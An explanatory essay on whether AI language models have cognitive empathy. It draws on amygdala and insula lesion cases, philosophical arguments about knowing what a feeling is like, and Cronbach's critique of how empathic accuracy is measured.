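# Cognitive empathy in machines: accurately inferring another's feelings without feeling them

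## What cognitive empathy is and what is asked about machines

Cognitive empathy is the ability to understand another person's state of mind, including their feelings, from that person's perspective. Psychologists and philosophers distinguish it from affective empathy, which is feeling something like what the other person feels. In people, the two usually occur together. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now name people's feelings as accurately as human participants do in tests, although the systems may feel nothing. Researchers disagree about whether such systems have cognitive empathy.

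Suppose Mara and a friend applied for the same job and the friend got it. Mara writes to her, "Congratulations, I mean it." Mara is a little pleased and mostly disappointed. An AI system is given the message and the background and asked what Mara feels. It answers "disappointed", which is roughly right, but it is harder to say whether the system understands what she feels.

The definition above comes from the philosopher Spaulding's *Cognitive Empathy* (2017). Her example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 gave journalists thousands of classified documents from the US National Security Agency. Some people consider him a traitor and others a hero, but understanding him means grasping why releasing the documents seemed best to him. The words "from her perspective" matter in the same way for Mara. An onlooker may believe that Mara never had a chance at the job and has no reason to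 be disappointed. If he concludes that she isn't disappointed, he is relying on his own view of her situation instead of hers.

Researchers call Mara the target, the person whose feelings are to be inferred, and call the person or system inferring them the perceiver. Empathic accuracy is how closely the perceiver's inferences match what the target actually thinks and feels. Researchers usually measure it against the target's own report.

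This kind of understanding comes in degrees. One perceiver may grasp only that Mara is sad. A better one also knows that she is sad about not getting the job and does not begrudge her friend the success. An even better one also knows why the job mattered to her, perhaps because of the salary, the years she had spent preparing for such a post, or the fact that she told her friend about the vacancy. The answer "disappointed" shows the first degree of understanding and hints at the second, but it leaves out the small pleasure Mara also feels, which keeps her message from being a lie.

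### Neighbouring phenomena

According to the psychologist Mark Davis, a recurrent problem in the field is that writers use "empathy" for two separate things: taking another person's role in thought and reacting emotionally to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* divides the emotional side further, and Mara's case illustrates the divisions.

A colleague who hears Mara's news and feels disappointed for her has affective empathy, provided that he feels it because she does and knows that the feeling is hers. His feeling must also be about the same thing as hers. If her message reminds him of a job he lost last week, he may be disappointed about his own life instead. In emotional contagion, a person picks up a feeling without being aware of whose it is. Someone who shares an office with Mara, for example, may grow gloomy over the afternoon and think the gloom is his own.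 Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, which developmental psychologists commonly interpret as contagion, though Spaulding, Svetlova and Read note in *The Nature of Empathy* that newborns may simply find the sound unpleasant.

Sympathy is concern for Mara and a wish that things go better for her. It does not require feeling anything like her disappointment, since detached recognition that she is having a bad day can prompt it. If her friend reads the message and mainly feels awkward about having won, psychologists call that personal distress, because the discomfort is about oneself.

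Cognitive empathy can occur without any of these. A rival at work could see exactly how disappointed Mara is and use that knowledge to hurt her. In *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) write that people can use an accurate understanding of others' thoughts and feelings for kind, neutral or malevolent ends. They suspect that the word "empathic" in "empathic accuracy" has led people to overestimate how closely such accuracy is linked to kindness.

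Cognitive empathy also differs from labelling expressions. A program can sort photographs of faces into "happy" and "sad", or messages into "positive" and "negative". It would very likely label "Congratulations, I mean it" as "positive", which is correct about the words but mostly wrong about Mara, because people often express something other than what they feel. Zaki and Ochsner (2011), in *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research*, point out that some people hide their states on purpose and that even those who are trying to be understood often give ambiguous signs. Inferring the state from the expression takes knowledge of the situation and usually of the person.

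### Theorising and simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed two main ways in which people do this. The first is theorising, which means inferring another's state, consciously or not, from knowledge of people in general, of this person and of her situation. Early versions of the idea held that people apply psychological laws much as physicists apply the theory of gravity. Spaulding describes its present defenders as proposing a looser process, an inference to the best explanation that draws on a large stock of information, including rules of thumb and models of how beliefs and desires lead to action. In Mara's case, the perceiver knows that people who apply for a job generally want it and are disappointed to lose it, that good manners call for congratulations whatever one feels, and that people tend to add "I mean it" when they expect to be doubted. He may also know that Mara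 values this friendship. He then compares explanations. If Mara were simply delighted, the reassurance would be odd, and if she were simply bitter, she would probably have written something colder or nothing. The explanation that best fits the message and the background is that she is mostly disappointed and a little pleased.

Simulation means working out another person's state of mind by imagining their situation and running one's own mental processes on it. The perceiver first asks what state of mind could have led Mara to write those words. He then pretends to have her likely beliefs and desires: I wanted this job, my friend has it, and I do not want to spoil this for her. He lets his mind respond as if these were real, notices a sinking feeling with some gladness mixed in, and attributes that feeling to Mara. His own reactions take the place of a general theory of how rejected applicants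 feel, but they are a good substitute only to the extent that he resembles her. Theorising has its own weaknesses. Most philosophers in this debate now think that people use both methods, and disagree about when they use each.

A machine needs information and a way to draw conclusions from it to theorise about Mara's feelings, but it needs processes that resemble hers closely enough to simulate them. Whether a system that has never been disappointed could have such processes is a separate and difficult question.

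### How a language model answers the question about Mara

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made the question pressing. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. During training it processes an enormous number of passages, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers usually then train it further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it responds as an assistant. When a user supplies Mara's message and asks what she feels, the model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. "Disappointed" appears because training has made it more probable here than "delighted". The training text includes many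 novels, letters and advice columns in which people congratulate a friend but are unhappy about losing to her.

This procedure produces good answers. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people recounting emotional events from their own lives. The models inferred the speakers' emotions at least as precisely as 127 students did, even though some of the students had watched the original videos and could see the speakers' faces and hear their voices. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article by emotion researchers on Springer Nature Communities, describes similar results on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, where six models averaged 81 per cent correct and people averaged 56 per cent. Some items test the causes of emotions, such as one that describes a man who suddenly feels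 afraid while walking home and asks which of four events most likely frightened him (the answer is footsteps in a dark alley). As recently as 2022, Park and Whang thought, in *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, that social robots would need much more technical progress before they could identify the causes of a person's feelings. Choosing the likeliest cause from four is easier than working out why this job mattered to Mara, but it requires more than naming an expression.

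Researchers interpret such results differently. The emotion researchers conclude that cognitive empathy "appears well within their capabilities", while affective empathy may stay out of reach. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, say that AI can already achieve cognitive empathy to a degree because it can detect and identify human emotions. That reason is too weak for the conclusion, since detecting an emotion may only mean labelling it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) more cautiously states that nobody yet knows whether language models' empathetic replies rest on structured internal representations of what the user feels or on the surface statistics of empathetic language. In Mara's case, the model could have produced "disappointed" either by forming some internal estimate of her position or by having learned that the word tends to follow "the friend got the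 job".

These works use some of the same terms differently, so they are easy to misread. *From Encoding to Generation* uses "affective empathy" for the capacity to produce a response that suits the other person's state, which a system could have without feeling anything. In the more common usage, which Tagesson and Stenseke follow, affective empathy means sharing the other person's experience. Warm wording is also poor evidence of understanding. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a reply can identify a user's feeling correctly without any warmth, or sound supportive while misreading the situation, so studies increasingly score understanding and warmth separately.

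The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Public discussion is usually about whether a machine can "truly empathize", the question posed in the publisher's description of the Cambridge volume *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That question combines understanding, shared feeling and care, but a machine could have understanding without the other two.

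### Two accounts

There are two broad accounts of when a perceiver has cognitive empathy. On the outcome-based account, a perceiver has it if its inferences about feelings are accurate enough, however it reaches them. On the mechanism-based account, the inferences must come from the right kind of process.

Authors seldom use these exact labels, and many switch between the two views without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry comes close to stating the disagreement when it questions the term "cognitive empathy". People often apply the term to any knowledge of another's state of mind, however they acquired it. By that usage, someone who learns that a stranger has been diagnosed with depression, and infers from what he knows of the illness that she is sad, has cognitive empathy for her. Yet many people expect empathy to involve knowing "from the inside" how things are for the other person.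 Spaulding's definition is broader, since she counts theorising as well as simulation as a route to cognitive empathy. A defender of the mechanism-based account can agree with her, because requiring the right kind of process does not by itself mean requiring simulation, still less feeling.

The contrast follows an older division in psychology between studying the processes of empathy and studying its outcomes. Davis's 1994 model covers both. It runs from antecedents, such as the perceiver's character and the situation, to processes and then outcomes within the perceiver, and finally to behaviour towards the target. Perspective-taking is one of the processes, and accuracy is one of the outcomes. *A randomized pragmatic feasibility trial to promote student perspective-taking*, which applies the model to health care, gives an example of accuracy in which a practitioner's inferences about a client's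 thoughts and feelings match what the client actually thinks and feels. If a colleague imagines himself in Mara's position, correctly concludes that she is disappointed and takes her to lunch, imagining her position is a process, the correct conclusion is an outcome within him, and the lunch is an outcome between them.

Davis's model describes how these stages connect, but not which of them a perceiver must have to count as empathic. For most of the field's history nobody had to choose, though psychologists tended to study one stage at a time. Zaki and Ochsner recount that in the first half of the twentieth century social psychologists ran scores of studies in search of "good judges", people with a general gift for reading others. In 1955 Lee Cronbach criticised how they measured accuracy, and most of them left the subject for more than 25 years. The research that replaced theirs examined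 perceivers' mental processes and largely ignored their accuracy. Zaki and Ochsner want researchers to study process and accuracy together again, which is sensible for research on people. Language models raise a different problem, because their accuracy is easy to record but the process behind it may be quite unlike anything in a human perceiver.

### Answer, record and capacity

Cronbach's criticism applies directly to machines. A perceiver who knows how common extraversion is in the population can assign that average to strangers without looking at them and still score as a fairly good judge. Similarly, on a test of a hundred messages from people who lost a job to a friend, eighty of whom were mostly disappointed, a system that always answers "disappointed" scores 80 per cent without reading the messages.

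Someone might be judging a single answer, a record of answers such as the 80 per cent, or a lasting capacity, which also covers cases that no test has included. A single answer is right or wrong, or, like "disappointed" for Mara, right but incomplete. The system that always replies "disappointed" has a right answer about Mara and a respectable record, but it lacks the capacity, because it would be wrong whenever it was asked about an applicant who had secretly hoped to be turned down.

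A poor record of reading others can understate a perceiver's ability. Park and Whang separate the capability to empathise from the tendency to do so, and the emotion researchers similarly distinguish what people can do at their best from what they usually do. People sometimes avoid reading others accurately because the truth would be uncomfortable. Mara's friend may be able to see the disappointment behind the message but prefer to take the congratulations at face value.

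Cognitive empathy is a capacity, so the one correct answer about Mara cannot show that the system has it. Defenders of both accounts can agree on that, but they disagree about what a long and varied record of correct answers would show. On the outcome-based account, a good enough record across enough kinds of people and situations would be sufficient evidence. On the mechanism-based account, we would still need to find out how the system arrived at its answers.

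## Whether a feeling can be understood without being felt

Many people would say that a system that has never been disappointed cannot understand Mara's disappointment. They could mean that a perceiver has to feel disappointment to recognise it accurately in someone else, that an unfeeling perceiver may recognise it but cannot know what it is like, or that nothing counts as empathic unless it shares Mara's feeling or cares about her. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each calls for different evidence. Studies of brain injury bear on recognition, while the claim about what a feeling is like rests on a philosophical argument. The dispute over the word "empathy" is partly about what people want from one another.

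### Recognising a feeling

If people recognise other people's feelings by having those feelings themselves, then those who lose a feeling should also lose the ability to recognise it in others. Some patients fit this prediction. The best known is a woman whom researchers call SM. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed both of her amygdalae, structures deep in the brain that help people respond to threats. In *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2010) exposed her to live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and showed her emotionally powerful films. She showed no fear and never reported more than a minimal amount. SM is also very poor at recognising fear in photographs of faces. A natural explanation is that most people recognise a frightened face partly by becoming slightly frightened themselves,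 and that SM cannot do this.

Very few people have such damage, and they differ considerably. In *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals*, Anderson, Lee, Damasio and colleagues gave the same sensitive test to nine people with damage to both amygdalae. As a group they were significantly worse than healthy people at recognising fear, but individual scores ranged from severely impaired to essentially normal, and most of the nine also had trouble with other negative emotions. In *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009) reviewed the published cases and counted half of the patients as recognising fear normally. Another single case better fits the pairing of reduced fear with trouble recognising it. *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces* describes SF, a 14-year-old with the same disease as SM, who reported less sensitivity to fear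 than ten healthy controls and had difficulty classifying fearful faces but not other expressions. A fearful face shown for only a tenth of a second still drew SF's attention.

SM's own difficulty was narrower than it first seemed. In *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues*, Atkinson, Heberlein and Adolphs tested whether she and AP, a second woman with the disease, could recognise fear that actors expressed with their bodies. The women saw photographs of actors in emotional postures with their faces blurred, and films of people walking in the dark with only small lights on their joints visible. Both recognised fear as well as healthy women did. SM also did so in short films of gestures, where her only clear error was calling angry movements "disgusted". The researchers counted an answer as correct if most people in a large separate group had given it. The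 results therefore show that SM and AP interpret bodies as other people do, which is slightly different from being right about what someone feels.

According to *Emotion*, a chapter in Gazzaniga's textbook of cognitive neuroscience, SM can also describe situations that would frighten people, uses words for fear properly and has no trouble identifying a frightened tone of voice. But when researchers asked her to draw fear, she scribbled for a few minutes and ended up with a drawing of a crawling baby. She could not say why.

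Atkinson and colleagues discuss an earlier patient who, unlike SM and AP, did poorly. He identified fear in only two of ten body postures, while healthy men and women of similar age averaged six and a half. His injury had spread to the thalamus and spared part of the amygdalae, so it is hard to say which damage caused his errors. Atkinson and colleagues also consider why SM and AP did so well. Seeing a frightened body might set off a simulation of fear by a route that bypasses the amygdala. Or the women might know that frightened people cower and sad people hang their heads, and infer the feeling from that. This second explanation, theorising, would not require them to feel any fear. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

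In an eye-tracking study, *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues (2005) found that SM did not spontaneously look at people's eyes, the most important feature for telling fear from other expressions. When they told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fearful faces became entirely normal, though BioEd Online reported that she stopped looking unless she was constantly reminded. The instruction is very unlikely to have restored her fear of snakes or haunted houses, so her errors seem to have come from missing information about the face rather than from a missing feeling. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concludes more broadly that people don't need the amygdala to feel fear or to perceive it, and that it contributes more to attention and to learning about threats.

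However, SM is not entirely without fear. Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, had SM and two other patients inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which the body treats as a sign of suffocation. All three felt fear and had panic attacks. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* reports that the researchers had predicted the gas would not frighten them. So SM can feel fear when the cause is inside her body, though apparently not in response to a snake. Her recovery on the face test suggests that a person can recognise fear without reacting fearfully to the face in front of her, but it does not show that someone who had never felt fear could do the same.

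#### Disgust

Bastiaansen and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers in a brain scanner smelled unpleasant odours through a mask and, separately, watched films of an actor sniffing a glass and looking disgusted. Both activated the same part of the insula, a region folded inside the brain that registers the state of the body. This overlap shows that the region is involved in both feeling and seeing disgust, but it does not show that people recognise disgust in others by feeling it themselves.

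Brain injuries provide a stronger test. A stroke damaged the insula and a neighbouring structure, the putamen, in a 25-year-old man, NK. *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss*, in Science News, reported that the neuroscientist Andrew Calder's group compared him with 20 uninjured adults and concluded that he had lost much of his ability both to feel disgust and to recognise signs of it in others. On questionnaires about how he would react to various scenarios, he scored much lower than the comparison group for disgust but not significantly differently for anger or fear, so a general loss of emotion is an unlikely explanation.

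Later cases have been less consistent. *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage* (Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues, 2020) cites a patient with a stroke of similar extent on the right side who both felt and recognised disgust normally. The study then compared four men with damage on the left, four with damage on the right and 19 healthy men. On a five-point scale of how intensely they felt disgust in daily life, the men with left-sided damage averaged 1.25 and the healthy men 2.47. On a test that combined speed and accuracy in recognising disgusted faces, the two groups scored 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1, a difference well within chance. This looks like weaker feeling with intact recognition, but four patients are too few to rule out a real deficit in recognition. On an average of all the disgust measures, the men with left-sided damage scored significantly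 below the healthy men.

Specialists still disagree about what the insula does. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*, a 2024 review, cites work in which damage to the front of the insula disrupted both the experience and the recognition of disgust. The study *Structural integrity of the insula and emotional facial recognition performance following stroke* instead supports a more general role in processing emotional expressions. If that is correct, NK may have trouble both feeling and recognizing disgust because a larger network was damaged, not because recognition depends directly on feeling.

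#### Psychopathy and alexithymia

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality marked by callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse. Research gives only weak support to the common film portrayal of people with psychopathy, who read their victims perfectly while feeling nothing for them. The review *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists weaker startle responses, less experience of fear and poorer recognition of fear from faces, bodies and voices, and compares these with the effects of amygdala damage. Psychopathy therefore seems to be another case in which people both feel an emotion less and recognize it less well in others.

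The evidence from psychopathy is open to the same doubts as the evidence from SM. In 2006 Mark Dadds and colleagues reported that boys with strong psychopathic traits were worse than other boys at recognising fearful faces, but that the difficulty temporarily disappeared when the researchers told them to look at the eyes. In 2012 Amy Dawel and colleagues combined 26 studies in a meta-analysis and found impairments in recognising several emotions besides fear and sadness. If people with psychopathy misread a wide range of emotions, lacking one matching feeling cannot fully explain this. The findings are also group averages, so they do not rule out an individual who feels little and reads others well.

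Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. It is common among autistic people, and psychologists disagree about how much of the trouble some autistic people have with others' emotions is due to it. In experiments that Richard Cook and colleagues published in 2013, people with more severe alexithymia were less precise in identifying facial expressions, while the severity of autism made no difference. They could still see that two expressions differed, but had trouble interpreting them. This finding connects understanding others with understanding oneself, but it does not show that people must feel an emotion to recognize it in someone else, because someone with alexithymia may feel a great deal without being able to say what they feel.

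These studies make it plausible that people often use their own feelings to recognise other people's, but they do not establish that people have to. Even a firm result about human brains would not settle what a machine needs, because a person who loses her usual method may have no good substitute, whereas a machine may have used a different method from the start. Nobody has established whether the language models that outscored people on tests of emotional intelligence feel anything. If they feel nothing, they show that a feeling can be understood without being felt, at least in written cases.

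### Knowing what a feeling is like

Suppose a perceiver correctly says that Mara is disappointed. Some philosophers hold that he may still not know how she feels, and that knowing this is the distinctive contribution of empathy. Their argument has four steps:

1. To know how Mara feels, a perceiver must know that she is disappointed and also know how disappointment feels.
2. To know how disappointment feels is to be able to think "disappointment feels like this", where "this" picks out a feeling of which the perceiver is conscious.
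3. He can have that thought only if he is in a state that feels like disappointment, or has been in one and can call it to mind.
4. So a perceiver who has never been in such a state does not know how Mara feels, however certain he is that she is disappointed.

This conclusion requires less than it seems to. Mara's colleague can know how she feels without feeling disappointed now, because he can recall how he felt last year when he lost a different job. He does not need to have had exactly her feeling, because feelings can be more or less alike. Someone who knows only that hers is unpleasant knows a little about how she feels, while someone who remembers being glad for a friend and sorry for himself knows much more. Her feeling also does not have to cause his. If the employer announces its decision at noon, he can imagine her reaction five minutes later, before hearing from her, and be right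 about how it feels. He does not have to care about her, so the rival who wants to hurt her could also know how she feels.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, which draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson about a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, yet she seems to learn something when she first sees red. If she does, complete knowledge about an experience can leave out what it is like. David Lewis replied that she gains no new fact, only new abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red. On his view, a perceiver who has never been disappointed would lack certain skills rather than information. He would still be limited, but the limitation might show up in what he can do.

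#### A person who has never grieved

Tomas is 22 and answers the telephone for a bereavement charity. Nobody close to him has died. A caller named Ruth tells him that she still sets out two cups every morning, that she shouted at the hospital receptionist, and that on some days she feels relieved and then hates herself for it. Tomas is well trained and has listened to hundreds of callers. He realises that she is grieving, that she was angry with the receptionist because she could do nothing about her husband's illness, and that she feels relieved because two exhausting years of nursing him are over. He also predicts that the first letter addressed to her alone will upset her more than the funeral did, and it does.

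By the argument above, there is something Tomas doesn't know. He cannot think "grief feels like this" and have grief in mind. When his own mother dies, he may well say that he had no idea. But he has missed people, lost things he could not replace and woken up having forgotten some piece of bad news. These experiences resemble parts of grief, and he can combine them in imagination to get a rough idea of how Ruth feels, which is consistent with the argument.

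Another volunteer, a widower, knows very well what grief was like for him. He never felt relieved, so he wrongly takes Ruth's relief as a sign that she did not love her husband. Tomas has never felt grief, but he understands her better in nearly every way that would help her. Having had a feeling therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will understand it in others, and it can mislead a perceiver who assumes that other people are like him.

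#### A machine that has never felt anything

Suppose a language model reads a transcript of Ruth's call and also identifies grief, explains the relief and predicts the effect of the letter. If it has never felt anything, it lacks the related experiences that Tomas can combine. It could not think "grief feels like this" even if "this" meant only that something feels bad. Its training text includes a great many descriptions of grief, often by people who were grieving as they wrote, and from these it can learn that grief comes in waves and that people compare it to fear. Anyone who accepts the third step will say that these descriptions convey what grief resembles and what it does to people, but not how it feels.

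This argument applies only if the model has no feelings. If an AI system does have feelings, and they are sufficiently like Ruth's, the argument gives no reason to deny that it knows how she feels. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that likeness, since a model trained on human writing would describe grief in human terms whether or not it had felt anything similar.

#### What naming, explaining and predicting require

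One reply is that a perceiver can name, explain and predict a feeling without knowing what it is like. To name Ruth's grief, Tomas has to distinguish it from depression or exhaustion. To explain it, he has to know what she has lost and what it meant to her. To predict it, he has to know what people in her position tend to do and how she differs from them. He manages all three. Similarly, a male obstetrician can know that a labour pain is severe, what is causing it and when it will get worse, although he will never have one.

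A defender of the argument might answer that experience improves these skills. Someone who has grieved may ask about the second cup, or sense that Ruth does not want to hear that time heals. If so, his advantage is that he makes better inferences, and an inexperienced perceiver could in principle match them by learning from others. If knowing what grief is like makes no difference to any inference, then it adds something to the perceiver's own mind that no test of accuracy could detect. A machine could then lack this knowledge and still answer every question about Ruth correctly.

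The philosopher Olivia Bailey suggests that "humane understanding" could still be missing. She uses the term for directly grasping another person's emotion as intelligible, and thinks that people can do this only through an emotionally engaged effort to take the other's perspective. A perceiver can know that it is reasonable for Mara to be disappointed at losing a job she wanted. He understands her humanely when he imagines her position and the loss itself strikes him as disappointing. Bailey also holds that people need others to understand them in this way, apart from any practical benefit.

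Whether cognitive empathy requires this much depends on what "from her perspective" means. If it includes what the other person's state feels like, an unfeeling system can have only partial cognitive empathy. Spaulding's Snowden example suggests a weaker reading, since people can understand his reasons without knowing how he felt on the day. The weaker reading also fits Tomas better. It is more accurate to say that he understands Ruth's state of mind well but does not know what one part of it is like than to say that he does not understand it. The same would be true of a machine whose answers were as good as his, except that the part it did not know would be larger.

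### Feeling, concern and the word "empathy"

Some critics would not call a machine empathetic even if it understood Ruth perfectly. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation, defines genuine empathy much as others define affective empathy, but adds that the emotion must suit the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. In her view, artificial systems do not qualify because they do not know what it is like to feel anything.

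Misselhorn grants that machines can recognise emotions from faces, voices and the meaning of words, so her argument does little to rule out cognitive empathy in machines. She also assumes that artificial systems feel nothing. Many people share that assumption, but it does not follow from her definition.

Misselhorn compares such systems with "what common sense calls a psychopath", someone who cannot empathise but reads emotions from outward signs, imitates empathy and uses the skill to manipulate people. The qualifier "common sense" matters, because people with psychopathy tend to be worse than average at recognising fear. The comparison still has some force as a description of risk. Misselhorn adds that machines, unlike psychopaths, get their purposes from their designers, who may want a driver to stay calm, a customer to buy something or a citizen to vote a certain way. But the comparison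 is worrying only if such systems read people well, which requires considerable cognitive empathy.

Her objection to using these systems in care and psychotherapy is about respect. She argues that a lonely or ill person is entitled to someone who can really take in their suffering, and that giving them a machine instead assumes it does not matter whether anybody is listening. This could be true even if the machine never misread the person's feelings, so it is a reason to doubt that accurate inference can replace care, but not that machines can infer feelings accurately.

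Perry's objection in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) also concerns the relationship between two people. People value an empathic reply less when they believe that AI has edited it. Perry proposes that a friend's empathy signals how close the two people are and whether the friend is likely to stand by the recipient in future. The signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or becomes automatic. Suppose Mara's friend writes back, "I know how much you wanted this." The sentence shows the same grasp of Mara's feelings whoever wrote it, but Mara learns much less about her friend if she discovers that a chatbot did. On this account, people may have good reasons to prefer human empathy that have no bearing on whether a machine understands them.

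Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) defend AI's expressions of empathy in *In praise of empathic AI*, but they do not answer these objections. They set aside whether AI can be empathic and ask whether these expressions can help the people who receive them. They cite a study in which health professionals compared replies to medical questions on an internet forum and rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of verified doctors. In their own trials, ChatGPT's sympathy did not decline over time, and it was as sympathetic to strangers and members of different groups as to anyone else, which people often are not. They also note that some people feel better after confiding in what they know is a chatbot.

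This evidence is about how replies sound and how people feel when they receive them. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that the raters in the forum study were outside experts, not the patients who had asked. A patient could find a warm reply inaccurate, and Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that any reply could be wrong about what someone feels. They list other dangers, including manipulation, sympathy for people who want to hurt others, and growing impatience with friends who get tired. They also take seriously an idea close to Perry's, that people feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them, and call it an open question. Neither their defence nor Perry's account settles how much ChatGPT understands, since a reader could fully accept either one and still hold that it understands nothing or a great deal.

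Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathic AI faces obstacles in principle, which better engineering would not remove, and that it cannot replace human empathy in health care. If the obstacle is that a machine does not share or care about a patient's suffering, it is an obstacle to affective empathy and care, like Misselhorn's. Halpern's earlier work on doctors suggests another obstacle, which would affect cognitive empathy directly. She holds that a doctor's emotional response guides attention to what matters to the patient. A doctor who feels uneasy when a patient jokes about his test results may ask one more question and learn that he is thinking of his father, who died of the same disease.

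If an unfeeling perceiver tends to miss such things, its lack of feeling will lead it to worse inferences and so damage its understanding. SM's case is a partial parallel. She misread fearful faces because she did not look at the eyes, but she read them normally when someone told her where to look. A language model might similarly learn from text which details matter to people, without any feeling to direct it. Testing whether it learns this well enough would mean looking for specific errors, such as correctly calling the patient anxious but never connecting his joke with his father.

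## How accuracy about feelings is measured

To say that a perceiver is wrong about Mara, a researcher needs an independent way to determine what she feels, called a standard of truth. Zaki and Ochsner recount that psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century used several, including the target's own ratings, the consensus of a group and expert opinion. Test designers can also derive the right answers from a theory of emotion. All of these standards would probably give "disappointed" for Mara, but any of them could be wrong about her.

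### Standards of truth

The obvious method is to ask Mara what she felt, but her answer can be wrong. She may tell a researcher that she was delighted because she does not want to seem petty. A week later, after a pleasant lunch with her friend, she may remember less disappointment than she felt. If she has trouble naming her feelings, she may sincerely report that she was tired. In all these cases, a perceiver who correctly answers "disappointed" is scored as wrong.

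Researchers could instead show the message and the background to a hundred people and treat the most common answer as correct, much as Atkinson's group did when they tested whether SM could recognise fear from bodies. The most common answer is a good guide to what people who write such messages usually feel. But if Mara applied only to please her father and is secretly relieved, the answer key is wrong about her. If the key allows only one word, it also leaves out her small pleasure for her friend.

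An expert might do better than the majority. A clinical psychologist has heard many people play down a loss and may notice what others miss. But she has never met Mara, and she may also infer feelings that Mara does not have, for example by taking "I mean it" as a sign of envy.

Many theories of emotion hold that a feeling depends on how a person judges an event, such as whether it helps or harms what she wants and who is to blame for it. A test designer can use such a theory to write an answer key. For example, an applicant who thinks she lost a job fairly will be disappointed, and one who thinks the panel cheated will be angry. This key does not depend on a vote about the right answer, but it does depend on the theory and the facts the designer puts into it. If Mara suspects that the friend who got the job knew someone on the panel, but the designer assumes she thinks the decision was fair,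 the key will be wrong even if the theory is true.

Researchers who study passing thoughts and feelings mostly rely on the target's report, because nobody else has direct access to them. Zaki and Ochsner describe another approach, called pragmatic accuracy, in which researchers judge an inference only by whether it helps the perceiver deal with the target. In their example, John's students need to know how strictly he grades but not how much he loves banjo music. Mara's friend may only need to know not to talk about her new office this week. The drawback is that false beliefs can be useful too. If the friend wrongly thought Mara was furious with her, she would avoid the subject just as carefully.

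### Dymond's scale and Cronbach's analysis

An accuracy score can be misleading even when the correct answers are known perfectly. In 1949 the psychologist Rosalind Dymond published *A scale for the measurement of empathic ability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*, she understood empathy as imaginatively transposing oneself into another's thinking, feeling and acting. In her test, two people spent a short time together and then filled in five-point ratings of six traits, including self-confidence, selfishness and sense of humour. Each person rated both herself and the other, and guessed how the other would rate each of them. The closer the guesses were to the other person's actual ratings, the more empathic the guesser was supposed to be. Dymond tried the test on 53 students and reported that it looked promising.

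Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded his well-known article of 1955, showed that such a score mixes several things. He used algebra to split the difference between a perceiver's guess and the target's answer into four parts:

- Elevation is the error of guessing too high or too low on average, across all targets and all questions.
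- Differential elevation is the error in judging which targets give higher ratings than others overall.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error in judging which questions get higher ratings from the group as a whole.
- Differential accuracy is the error that remains, in judging how a particular target differs from the others on a particular question.

A smaller number is better for all four parts, even though the last two have "accuracy" in their names. The average squared error is the sum of the four parts, each squared and averaged over all targets and questions. A perceiver can therefore score well without knowing anything about the individual targets, by using the same part of the scale as everyone else and knowing what people in general are like.

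In an invented example, Mara, Ben and Chloe have each applied for a job that went to a friend, and each rates three of their own feelings from 0 to 10. A perceiver who has never met them knows how rejected applicants feel on average and gives the same three ratings for each person.

| | Disappointed | Glad for the friend | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | 2 |
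| The perceiver's guess for each of them | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Three of his nine guesses are exactly right and the other six are off by one point, so his average error is two-thirds of a point on a ten-point scale. His guesses average 4 and so do the ratings of each target, so he makes no error of elevation or differential elevation. He also makes no error about the average for each feeling, which leaves all of his error in differential accuracy. If someone showed him the three sets of ratings without the names, he could not tell which was Mara's.

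Now suppose that a friend of all three people knows exactly how they differ in disappointment, pleasure and anger, but puts every rating two points too high. Her average error is 2, three times his. A score based on the size of the errors would rank her as less empathic than him, although she can tell the three people apart and he cannot. Correlating the guesses with the ratings separately for each person does not solve the problem either. His correlations are above 0.9 for all three, because all three are much more disappointed than pleased or angry.

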